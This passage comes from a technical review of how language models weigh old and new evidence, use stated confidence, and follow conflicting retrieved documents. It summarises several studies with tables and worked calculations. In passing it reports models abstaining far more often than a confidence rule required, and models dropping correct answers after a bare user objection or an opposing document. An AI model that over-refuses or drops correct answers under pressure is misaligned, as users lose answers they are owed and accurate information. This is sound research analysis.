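
p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The reader needs only the two counts to work this out, so a *record* that lists every toss in order and a *summary* that gives the counts provide the same evidence and should have the same weight.

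Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters some old evidence in one of these forms. They then added m new tosses, usually 16, and asked for an estimate. Across many trials they varied π, the share of heads in the old evidence, and κ, the share of heads in the new tosses. They fitted a straight-line formula to the answers and calculated the weight w from it:

p_post = c + aπ + Sκ

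w = m × a/S

Here p_post is the estimate after the new tosses, and c is a constant. The slope a measures how much the old evidence still affects the estimate, and S measures the effect of the new tosses. For an ideal reader of 64 old and 16 new tosses, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so the weight w = 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64. If a model's answers give a = 0.50 and S = 0.40, w is 20, so the 64 old tosses count as only 20.

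The nine models weighted 64 observations as if there were between 20 and 53 of them when they were presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they were presented as a summary. The wording of the question also mattered. Li and colleagues asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal reader would use the same estimate for both. The table gives the weights for five of the larger models; every entry should be 64.

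| Model | Next 100 tosses: record | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

These differences affect the final estimate. Suppose the old evidence suggests 50% heads, and 12 of the 16 new tosses are heads. A reader who gives the old evidence its proper weight of 64 would estimate about 55% heads. A weight of 151 would give about 52%, and a weight of 8.7 would give about 66%.

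Li and colleagues also checked this without the formula. They picked cases in which a record and a summary of 64 tosses had led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved about equally far after both, but only when the question was about the next toss.

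The three smallest models hardly used the number of observations in a summary. Raising the stated number from 8 to 64 should multiply the weight by 8, but it multiplied the weight by only 0.7 to 3.5 for questions about the next 100 tosses and by 0.8 to 1.7 for questions about the next toss. Some larger models made the opposite error. In Qwen3.8-27B, the same change multiplied the weight by 15.

The way the new tosses were written also mattered. The 16 new tosses had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's next-toss probabilities when they continued the line that held the old record instead of starting a new one. Stating new tosses as a count moved estimates about twice as far as listing the same tosses individually.

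Another condition more closely resembles a retrieved document with a reliability label. The prompt said that a source's earlier reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time and then gave the source's estimate of the chance of heads. A careful reader would discount the 55% source from the start and drop either source's estimate if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran locally, only Qwen3-32B did both.

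Llama-3.1-8B treated the source's estimate as fixed when asked about the next 100 tosses, and did not revise it after seeing 16 new tosses. When asked about the next toss, it gave the same estimate as much weight as 54 observed tosses. Knowing whether a model accepts a document's claim is therefore not enough to tell how easily the next document could change its answer.

Letting a model reason before answering removed most of the error. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the same 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether the observations came as a record or as a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong total. Li and colleagues conclude that the models estimate the weight of the evidence each time from the text they are given, rather than keeping a running count.

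They also tested three proprietary models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both records and summaries a weight near 64, although the researchers could not switch off Claude's reasoning. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

Coin tosses are convenient because each case has an exact right answer. Most documents don't include counts of outcomes, and Li and colleagues did not test retrieval. If the result also holds for retrieved documents, though, a system that summarizes passages before a model reads them may change how confident the model is in their content. No single correction would fix this, because one model may give a summary too much weight and another too little.

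### A pull toward whatever text is present

None of the three faults explains all of this evidence. The lower ranking of "might be" rules out complete indifference to certainty, although small models nearly ignored the difference between 8 observations and 64. Misreading probably explains some errors with words, but it is a less natural explanation for the large errors models also make when the label is a number.

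When Gemma 3 12B took advice from another model, the adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% was uninformative. Gemma's cut-off of 77% for that adviser implies that it acted as if the advice multiplied the odds of the other answer by 3.3 (0.77/0.23). The same calculation for the other advisers shows how far Gemma's choices departed from Bayes' rule.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Factor by which the advice should multiply the odds | Factor implied by Gemma's choices | Implied factor divided by the correct one |
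|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 24 | 10.3 |

The last column rises, whereas a fixed preference for the advice would keep it constant, so Gemma must also have overreacted to the stated accuracy or given its own confidence too little weight. Neither error can explain the first row, where the stated accuracy is 50%. Advice no better than a coin flip gives a model no evidence to overreact to, and a model that only undervalued its own confidence would still keep any answer it thought more likely than not. Unless Gemma took "50% accurate" to mean better than a coin flip, it had a preference for the advice that did not depend on the adviser's quality.

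Opinions have a similar effect. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models made choices about housing, energy and work, with or without an opinion in the context. An opinion in favor of renting raised the probability of choosing to rent by 32.7 percentage points, and one in favor of buying raised the probability of choosing to buy by 22.9 points. Reminding the models to be objective lowered these effects only to 26.3 and 20.3 points. Across six opinions, the reminder reduced the average effect from 20.5 points to 17.0, or by about a sixth.

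The reminder did not state how reliable the opinions were, and whether to rent or buy has no single right answer that a model could recall. A document may therefore influence a model less when it contradicts a fact the model can reliably recall. A closer test would attach a 50% label to documents on two-option factual questions and compare the model's answers with those it gives without a document.

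## Interventions and internal measurements: does stated confidence drive behaviour?

A link between a model's stated confidence and its resistance to a contradicting document may only reflect how well the model knows the fact. An intervention can test this by changing the confidence without changing the knowledge. An experimenter can change the internal state that produces the confidence rating, or edit the rating in the text the model reads. The effects can differ, because editing the rating doesn't change the state that produced it but may still change whether the model follows the document.

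Most of the experiments on this question test whether a model withholds its answer or asks for help, not whether it follows a document.

### Predicting whether a model commits to its answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran (2026) has a model answer a question and then, in a separate request, rate its confidence in that answer. A third request shows the model the question and its answer, but not the rating. The model either commits to the answer, which goes to a fictitious user, or abstains, in which case the user gets "I don't know". The rating request does not mention abstaining.

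Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning. The models answered 2,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, each converted to multiple choice with four options, and 500 ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro. The gap in the table is a score's AUROC for predicting abstention minus its AUROC for predicting correctness.

| Confidence score | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
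|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten classes | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Token probability, after temperature scaling | 0.62–0.80 | +0.018 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Stated confidence thus predicted a model's behaviour better than it predicted whether the model was right, while token probability predicted both about equally well. The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time. Four reasoning models showed a similar median gap of +0.16 on the ten-class scale. The gaps persisted when Kumaran removed the abstention prompt's warning that some questions had no correct option, although this cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

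Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as a readout of the model's readiness to commit, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. The invented Model A in the first section is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is always 90% or 60% and predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. If it abstained whenever its confidence was 60%, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly and the gap would be 0.30, even though its confidence only estimated correctness.

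### Removing the evidence for the answer

Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for by fitting a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then keeping the difference between the stated and predicted values, or *residual*. If the line predicts 80% for an answer and the stated confidence is 90%, the residual is +10 points.

For the ten-class ratings, the part of stated confidence that token probability could not account for predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 but correctness with only 0.49. In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that stated confidence could not account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

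Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and would predict neither commitment nor correctness. This holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. Suppose a model overestimates the chance that an answer is correct because the name sounds familiar. That error could raise both its stated confidence and its tendency to commit to the answer. The residual would then predict commitment but not correctness, even though the rating was still an estimate of correctness.

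The analysis therefore shows that stated confidence and the decision share something beyond good evidence for the answer, but not whether that is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Part of the overlap may also come from the prompts. The model sees its own answer both when it rates its confidence and when it decides, but the token probabilities come from an earlier prompt without the answer.

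### Reading and changing the internal state

Kumaran also used *linear probes* to look for signs of the decision inside Gemma 4 31B. These simple classifiers predict something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes used activations from just after the model's answer, before any mention of abstaining.

A probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than the three confidence scores combined. Another probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options or an answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. The activations after the answer also formed two fairly distinct clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

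Much of the decision therefore seems to be settled before the model gets the choice. The comparison with correctness is less informative, because the model makes the decision itself, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have, and a probe can't recover information that isn't in the activations.

*Activation steering* adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations while it runs, to test whether an internal state affects behaviour. Kumaran averaged the activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran then removed the part that this vector shared with an equivalent one for token probability, leaving a vector specific to stated confidence.

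Pushing Gemma 4 toward low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often on 200 other questions. Pushing it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway. The direction specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate. Kumaran did not run this test on Gemma 3, where the two original vectors were too similar to separate cleanly.

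This is causal evidence about the internal state, but not about the rating. The rating can't have influenced the decision, because it was not in the model's input when the decision was made. Kumaran claims that the rating and the decision both reflect a shared internal state. Correcting a stated 95% to 70% afterward would therefore leave the decision unchanged, unless someone put the new number in the prompt.

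### A larger effect in an earlier experiment

The earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B while it answered four-option questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

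The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step. They attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model converted confidence into a decision.

The large effect is less surprising given how the vector was built. It comes from comparing cases where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases where the two were closer, so adding it should make abstaining less probable whether or not it represents confidence in general. The later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids this problem because its vectors come from activations recorded before the model had an option to abstain.

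Steering also had a much larger effect on how often the model answered than on how well it chose which questions to answer. Between the two steering extremes, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The evidence on stated confidence in this study is correlational. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even when the regression included token probability. The result also held after isotonic regression corrected the stated scores.

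The researchers also told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained far too often. When its token-probability confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, although the rule required it to answer. A prompt such as "use the document only if you are less than 70% sure" may therefore be a poor substitute for applying the threshold outside the model.

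### Inserting doubt into the text

A confidence statement can affect behaviour directly if it stays in the text that the model reads. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested this by adding either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of a model's reasoning. Everything before the added sentence was identical. The model could then reason further before answering or calling a tool for help.

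Nine open models worked on two sets of multi-step questions. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the model called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, with a range of 1.3 to 66.5. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

The changes were poorly aimed. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a changed decision as well aimed if the model switched to delegating a problem it had failed alone or to answering one it had solved alone. A median of 42% of the changes were well aimed, and the median improvement over changing decisions at random was only 2 points. The best result was 18.8 points better than random, for Qwen3-4B on one task, and the worst was 7.9 points below random, for Gemma4-E2B on the same task.

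The inserted sentence contained no information about the problem, so to delegate the right problems, a model had to accept the doubt where it was likely to fail and dismiss it elsewhere. A model that always followed the sentence would do no better than one that delegated at random. The models did have some relevant information, since without any inserted sentence, their delegation rate was a median of 5.6 points higher on problems they failed alone than on those they solved.

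The wording can affect behaviour for reasons other than confidence. The neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" usually had little effect, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's delegation rate by 31.4 points on one task.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) inserted numbers instead of sentences. Four models solved mathematics problems and rated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution. The models' average confidence at that error was still between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position, the ratings separated errors from sound steps with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

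Theron then replaced the ratings at the error with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. It also did this after sound steps to measure how much harm false alarms do. The table shows how often the model reached the right final answer.

| Model | Error, 95% inserted | Error, 10% inserted | Sound step, 95% inserted | Sound step, 10% inserted | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
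| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 45% |

Break-even precision is the share of low ratings that must follow real errors for the ratings to do more good than harm. For Llama, a low rating gains 10.2 points after an error and loses 13.0 points after a sound step, so the break-even precision is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0) = 56%.

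In both experiments, the confidence statement changed what the model did next, unlike the unseen ratings in Kumaran's abstention test. But the researchers wrote those statements, and Theron's models almost never expressed such doubt when they made errors, so in normal use their ratings would seldom prompt a correction. Lowering every rating would not help much, because it would also disrupt sound reasoning.

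### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

A model may state the wrong confidence because it lacks information about its accuracy, or because it has that information but its rating doesn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the second explanation. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In some runs the models solved problems without rating their confidence, and in others they rated their confidence without solving anything.

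In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's predictions of how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. Another probe predicted stated confidence. The directions the two probes used were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The model's activations could therefore change along the confidence direction with almost no change along the accuracy direction.

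Problems with higher predicted accuracy may still tend to get higher stated confidence, because activations can vary along two perpendicular directions together. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar got different results when they instead defined the directions by subtracting average activations. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same run.

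Steering along the confidence direction changed stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average was 45% without steering, 18% with strong downward steering and 86% with strong upward steering. A vector built from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia and general-knowledge questions.

Miao and Ungar used this to correct each rating separately. A probe estimated the model's chance of solving a problem, and they chose the steering strength expected to make the model state that number as its confidence. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This correction can also improve the ranking of answers, because the probe adds information.

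The models solved the problems in a separate, unsteered run, so steering improved their confidence ratings without changing their answers. The experiment included no later decision to commit, delegate or follow a document. When the models rated their confidence and solved the problem in the same run, stronger steering reduced their accuracy. If a model steered in this way follows a document more often, an experimenter can't assume that confidence caused the change, because the steering may also have made the model worse at answering.

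### Errors planted in the context

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) come closer to the problem of a false document. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a wrong result, such as a value ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, to see whether the models registered the error and whether it made the final answer wrong.

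Linear probes separated contexts with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of the probes' training. Yet the models' stated confidence gave almost no sign of a problem. It took only two values, and their error rates were indistinguishable.

The probes also did not predict which planted errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. These figures are probably imprecise because few answers changed from right to wrong. The models without extended reasoning answered only 23–31% of the clean problems correctly, and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

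After the model redid the corrupted step, the probes flagged an error much less often, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it when answering. Similarly, when a model reads a false document and reports high confidence in its claim, the model's activations might contain signs of the conflict that don't affect the rating.

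A planted arithmetic error still differs from a conflicting document in two ways. The model can recalculate the value instead of recalling a fact, and the error appears as the model's own earlier answer, not as a claim from an outside source. Jeripity Venkata's results show that the second difference can matter, since models followed documents less often when their earlier answer appeared as their own turn.

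### When actions contradict confidence

If stated confidence expresses readiness to commit, it might also predict other actions. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with three kinds of action in seven models. They did not change the models' confidence, so their results are correlational.

In one test, models estimated the probability of future events and then bet on them at given market odds. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own estimate favored, and the GPT models often bet against their estimates more than half the time. In a second test, models were told to use a reliable search tool only if they were unsure of an answer. They generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate at best for most models and close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence.

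The betting result is partly open to another explanation, because market odds are evidence too. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 90%. Based on its original estimate, the model should bet against the event. But if it treats the market's figure as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 95% and it should bet on the event. Models were told to bet in line with their beliefs, but a model could have revised those beliefs after seeing the odds, just as it might after reading a document.

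The third test most closely resembles giving a model a conflicting document. After a model answered, a user told it that the answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether it changed its answer. Models tended to keep answers in which they had more confidence, but the relationship was again only moderate. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities and repeated samples, not from stated ratings. The user offered no alternative answer or evidence, so a model could change its answer without adopting someone else's claim.

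Calibration only weakly predicted whether a model's actions matched its confidence. The correlation averaged 0.17 across the tests, compared with 0.51 for task accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but they fit the earlier argument that a score can match accuracy well without predicting behaviour.

These results limit the claim that stated confidence expresses readiness to commit, but they don't refute it. Kumaran's models decided whether to stand by an answer in front of them, with no new evidence. A bet adds market odds, and the search test repeats the question in a new conversation. Stated confidence may express readiness to stand by a particular answer in a particular setting, rather than a general disposition that governs every later action.

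### From abstaining to following a document

None of these experiments changed a model's confidence and then measured whether it followed a conflicting document. Both abstention studies tested whether a model would withhold its answer. Saxena and Upadhyay tested delegation, Theron tested self-correction, and Miao and Ungar tested only the stated confidence number. The experiments with planted errors and user challenges used faulty or contrary text, but neither manipulated confidence.

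The abstention results make it plausible that a model's internal confidence affects how it treats a document, but they don't establish the size or even the direction of the effect, because abstaining requires judging one answer and following a document requires comparing two. Suppose a model is 80% sure of Trikonis and reads a document naming Nutter that is 70% likely to be right. By the earlier formula, the odds in Nutter's favor are 0.58, so the model should keep Trikonis. If steering halves the model's odds that Trikonis is right, the odds in Nutter's favor rise to 1.17, and the model should switch.

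But steering might make the model doubt every answer, including the document's. If steering also halves the odds that the document is right, the figure returns to 0.58 and the model should still keep Trikonis. The model might also respond to the added doubt by abstaining, which would lower the follow rate.

A rival answer can also affect whether a model keeps its own answer more than its initial readiness to commit does. In the debate between copies of GPT-4o, stated confidence barely distinguished copies that switched to another copy's answer from those that kept their own. A model may readily answer a user when nothing contradicts it and still abandon that answer after one opposing sentence.

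A direct test would record the model's answer and confidence in one session. In a second session, it would steer the model along the direction specific to stated confidence while the model reads a document that conflicts with that answer. The test would count separately how often the model adopts the document's answer, keeps its own, or abstains. Running the same steering without a document would show how many answers change anyway, and adding a random vector of equal size would show how much change any disturbance of that size causes. Varying the document's stated reliability would help show whether steering had made the model less sure of only its own answer or of the document as well.

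## Experiments that remap certainty scores

Anyone who can see a model's certainty score can replace it with another, whereas steering the model requires access to its activations. Whether replacing the score changes how much the model relies on a document depends on where the new score is used.

Shayegh and colleagues tested a strategy that combined reminders, recalibrated certainty and simpler documents, and it cut obedience errors by 25% on average. If a model's responses were typically 20 points away from the certainty they should have matched, a cut of that size would reduce the gap to 15 points.

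The 25% figure is for the whole strategy, not recalibration alone. The steps probably also depend on one another. Lowering the label on the document about Nutter helps only if the model can still recall Trikonis, and the reminder is meant to help it do that.

Changing the text a model is given can shift how much the model relies on it, without using certainty scores. *ClashEval* added four related documents to the original one, and GPT-4o then replaced a correct answer from memory with the original document's wrong one in 38% of cases, down from 58%. When only the document was right, GPT-4o still took its answer 87% of the time, down from 90%. The trade-off was worse for Claude Opus, whose rate of taking wrong answers fell from 29% to 24% while its rate of taking right ones fell from 90% to 78%.

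Obedience error can also fall without the model's answer changing. Suppose a note gives the document naming Nutter a 20% chance of being right, and the model answers Nutter with 70% confidence. Changing the 70% to 20% afterward removes the error, but the model has still followed a document it should have rejected. Rewriting the note before the model reads it could change the answer back to Trikonis.

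### Writing 30 to obtain 60

The two kinds of rewriting need different mappings. For example, if a model treated a document marked 30% as 60% reliable, an engineer who knew the document was 60% reliable should mark it 30%. The model would then treat the document correctly, although the number would look wrong to a person.

Let h(x) be the reliability the model acts on when the label is x. To make the model act on a reliability r, the engineer writes the label h⁻¹(r). To fit h, the engineer tests a range of labels on questions where the model has no preference of its own, and records how sure the model becomes of the document's answer. This doesn't require knowing the right answers.

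Unlike this remapping, correcting a source that overstates its reliability requires the right answers. An engineer may need both corrections. If a source marks its documents 90% but is right 60% of the time, correcting the overstatement lowers the score to 60%, and the remapping then lowers it to 30%. Without the remapping, the document would be marked 60%, and this model would treat it as more than 60% reliable.

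Some faults can't be corrected this way. Of the three faulty models invented earlier, one ignored the label, another moved it halfway toward 50%, and the third multiplied the odds of the document's answer by four. The table shows the label each model would need to act on the reliability in the left-hand column.

| Reliability wanted | Model that ignores the label | Model that misreads the label | Model that prefers the document |
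|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None works | None works | 6% |
| 60% | None works | 70% | 27% |
| 80% | Any label | None works | 50% |

The model that misreads labels always acts as if the reliability were between 25% and 75%, even when the label is 0% or 100%. The model biased toward the document is the easiest to correct, because dividing the odds on the label by four cancels its bias exactly.

The curve h may also change with the document. If a model relies more on complex texts, a curve measured on single sentences will give labels that are too high for long reports. Simplifying the documents could therefore improve relabelling, which is another reason not to split the 25% into separate shares.

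### Comparing percentiles instead of probabilities

*ClashEval* tested a correction applied to a model's outputs in 2024. The model answers each question twice, once without the document and once with it, and a rule outside the model picks one of the answers. In the simpler version, the rule picks the answer with the higher average token probability.

That comparison favors answers given with a document. Their probabilities are mostly high, probably because the model can copy the answer from the text, while probabilities for memory answers are spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. The rule would choose a document-based answer with a probability of 0.95 over a memory answer with 0.80, even if the first is among the model's least certain document-based answers and the second is among its most certain memory answers.

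The researchers therefore replaced each probability with its percentile among scores of the same kind. If 0.80 is higher than 75% of the memory scores and 0.95 is higher than only 40% of the document-based ones, the rule now keeps the memory answer. Converting each kind separately preserves the order of scores within that kind, but it can reverse the order between a memory score and a document-based one.

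The table covers cases where exactly one of the two sources is right. Each cell gives the results with no correction, with raw probabilities, and with percentiles.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrongly took the document's answer | Wrongly kept the memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 69.3 / 75.4% | 30.4 / 19.4 / 10.7% | 2.1 / 4.3 / 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9 / 59.6 / 70.1% | 31.3 / 25.3 / 11.0% | 2.8 / 5.6 / 14.7% |
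| Llama-3 | 50.0 / 55.6 / 64.9% | 26.4 / 23.5 / 11.1% | 2.1 / 4.6 / 18.8% |

The scores carry information about which answer is right. When the researchers swapped in memory answers at random until GPT-4o wrongly kept 8.5% of them, its accuracy was only 57.5%.

GPT-4o and Llama-3 improved in accuracy by similar amounts, but for different reasons. GPT-4o gained 13.9 points, almost entirely because it took fewer wrong answers from documents. Llama-3 gained 14.9 points overall. It gained 15.3 points by taking fewer wrong answers from documents, but lost 16.7 by keeping more wrong answers from memory. Its net improvement came from giving fewer replies that matched neither source and were therefore wrong whichever source one trusted. These fell from 21.5% of cases to 5.2%.

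The result also depends on how often the documents are right. The figures in the table give equal weight to cases where only the memory answer is right and cases where only the document is. The percentile rule cut GPT-4o's rate of wrongly taking the document's answer from 61% to 21% in the first group, but raised its rate of wrongly keeping the memory answer from 4% to 17% in the second. If the document were right in 95% of these cases, the combined error rate would rise from 7% to 17%. The rule stops helping GPT-4o once the document is right in about three-quarters of them. The researchers warn that their dataset contains more wrong documents than is typical in practice.

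The percentiles help explain this because, by definition, half of the memory answers and half of the document-based answers are above the 50th percentile. If the two rankings are unrelated, the memory answer is chosen about half the time, however good the documents are. That suits a test in which each source is right equally often, but a search tool with mostly reliable documents would need a rule that favors the documents.

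*ClashEval* calls the percentile scores "calibrated", but the mapping is based on the distribution of the scores, not on whether the answers were correct. A score at the 75th percentile therefore doesn't mean that an answer from memory is 75% likely to be correct. GPT-4o's answers from memory had similar average token probabilities on news questions (0.47) and Olympic records (0.50), but 9% of the news answers were correct, compared with 63% of the answers about records.

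GPT-4o gave the same two answers, one with the document and one without, under every version of the rule, so remapping the scores did not change how the model responds to a document. The system as a whole relied on documents less because the rule more often returned the answer given without one.

### A gate with a 0.90 cut-off

In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a gate that combines the model's confidence with a judgement of the document. They tested it on *ClashEval* questions with both original and altered documents.

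The judgement comes from a debate among copies of a language model. A defender sees the document and argues for the answer based on it. A critic sees only the question and argues for the memory answer. A judge reads the exchange and rules after each round on whether the document is reasonable, and the gate uses the verdict on which the judge settles. It then combines that verdict with the token-probability confidence of the memory answer:

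| Judge's verdict on the document | Confidence of 0.90 or more | Confidence below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Answer given with the document | Answer given with the document |
| Unreasonable | Memory answer | Abstain |

The confidence cut-off applies only if the judge rejects the document. If the judge finds the document reasonable, a model with a confidence of 0.99 in its memory answer, Trikonis, will still return Nutter if that is its answer with the document in view.

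Remapping the confidence score would therefore change how often this gate abstains or returns the memory answer, but not how often it returns the document-based answer. For example, if temperature scaling lowered a score from 0.95 to 0.70 and the cut-off stayed at 0.90, the gate would abstain instead of returning the memory answer.

The researchers checked the cut-off against correctness but did not remap the score. They sampled 32 answers to each question and called the fact "highly known" if at least 85% of the samples were right. In all five models tested, more than 88% of the questions with a confidence of at least 0.90 were about highly known facts, and above 0.95 the share exceeded 95%. These results support keeping a memory answer once something else has discredited the document, but they don't show that 0.90 is the right cut-off for preferring memory over a document of a given reliability.

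Without a gate, how reliably a model recalled a fact also predicted whether it followed an altered document. In tests with a few worked examples in the prompt and dates changed by 20 to 200 years, reliance on the document dropped quickly for facts the model recalled reliably as the error grew. For facts it seldom or never recalled, reliance stayed above 70% even for the largest errors. Low confidence may therefore identify cases where a model will repeat an absurd date, although in most of them it would not have given the right date anyway.

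The next table compares the full gate with the same model prompted in that ordinary way. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of correct documents at which the two are equally accurate. Above that share, the gate is less accurate than the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Original documents: ordinary / gate | Altered documents: ordinary / gate | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
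| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3 / 95.7% | 9.0 / 29.7% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 / 94.7% | 42.3 / 54.5% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7 / 95.3% | 16.3 / 49.9% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7 / 91.0% | 43.0 / 47.9% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 98.7 / 95.0% | 9.7 / 28.4% | 83% |

With equal numbers of original and altered documents, the gate raised overall accuracy for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which fell from 70.9% to 69.8%. With a search tool whose documents are right 95% of the time, all five models would do better without the gate, at least if a wrong answer is no worse than an abstention.

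The scores on altered documents may also overstate the gate's benefit. On those questions, GPT-4o scored 54.5% with the gate and 50.0% when it always used its memory answer. A gate that can only fall back on memory or abstain should rarely beat memory by that much when the documents are wrong. This may be because the scores leave out abstentions, in which case part of the gain comes from declining hard questions.

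The debate itself can shift reliance on the document without any change in confidence. Zhou and colleagues also tried a more conventional debate, in which two debaters start from the two rival answers and a judge decides. The longer the debate went on, the more often the judge sided with the document, whether or not it was correct. With GPT-4o, accuracy on original documents rose from 70% after one round to 96% after five, while accuracy on altered ones fell from 57% to 45%.

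### Mappings judged only by correctness

Most studies of post-hoc mappings include no conflicting documents and measure only whether the corrected score matches correctness. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of correctness in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. In response calibration, the score estimates whether one particular response is right, while in capability calibration it estimates how often the model would be right if asked the same question many times.

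Suppose a model names the right director in 60% of its samples and a wrong one in the other 40%. A perfect score for a single response would be 100% for the right name and 0% for the wrong one, while a perfect score for the model's capability would be 60% for either. A gate that already has a particular memory answer needs the single-response score, because the capability score is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

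The squared errors of the two kinds of score are closely related. For a question with a confidence of s and an expected accuracy of μ,

(s − μ)² = E[(s − C)²] − μ(1 − μ)

Here C is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over the model's possible responses. If μ = 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.33 against single responses. Subtracting 0.24 for the randomness of the responses leaves 0.09. A confidence of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24, so the same subtraction leaves zero.

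The subtracted term doesn't contain s. Isotonic regression minimises squared error, so with enough data it arrives at the same mapping whether one fits it to single responses or to expected accuracy, though the fit to expected accuracy is less noisy. This holds if the confidence score depends only on the question, but may not hold if the score changes with the response.

Neither version uses information about documents. The two invented models below state the same confidence and are right equally often. Each answers 100 questions at every confidence level, and a document contradicts every answer.

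| Stated confidence | Right from memory | Score after isotonic regression | Model C follows | Model D follows |
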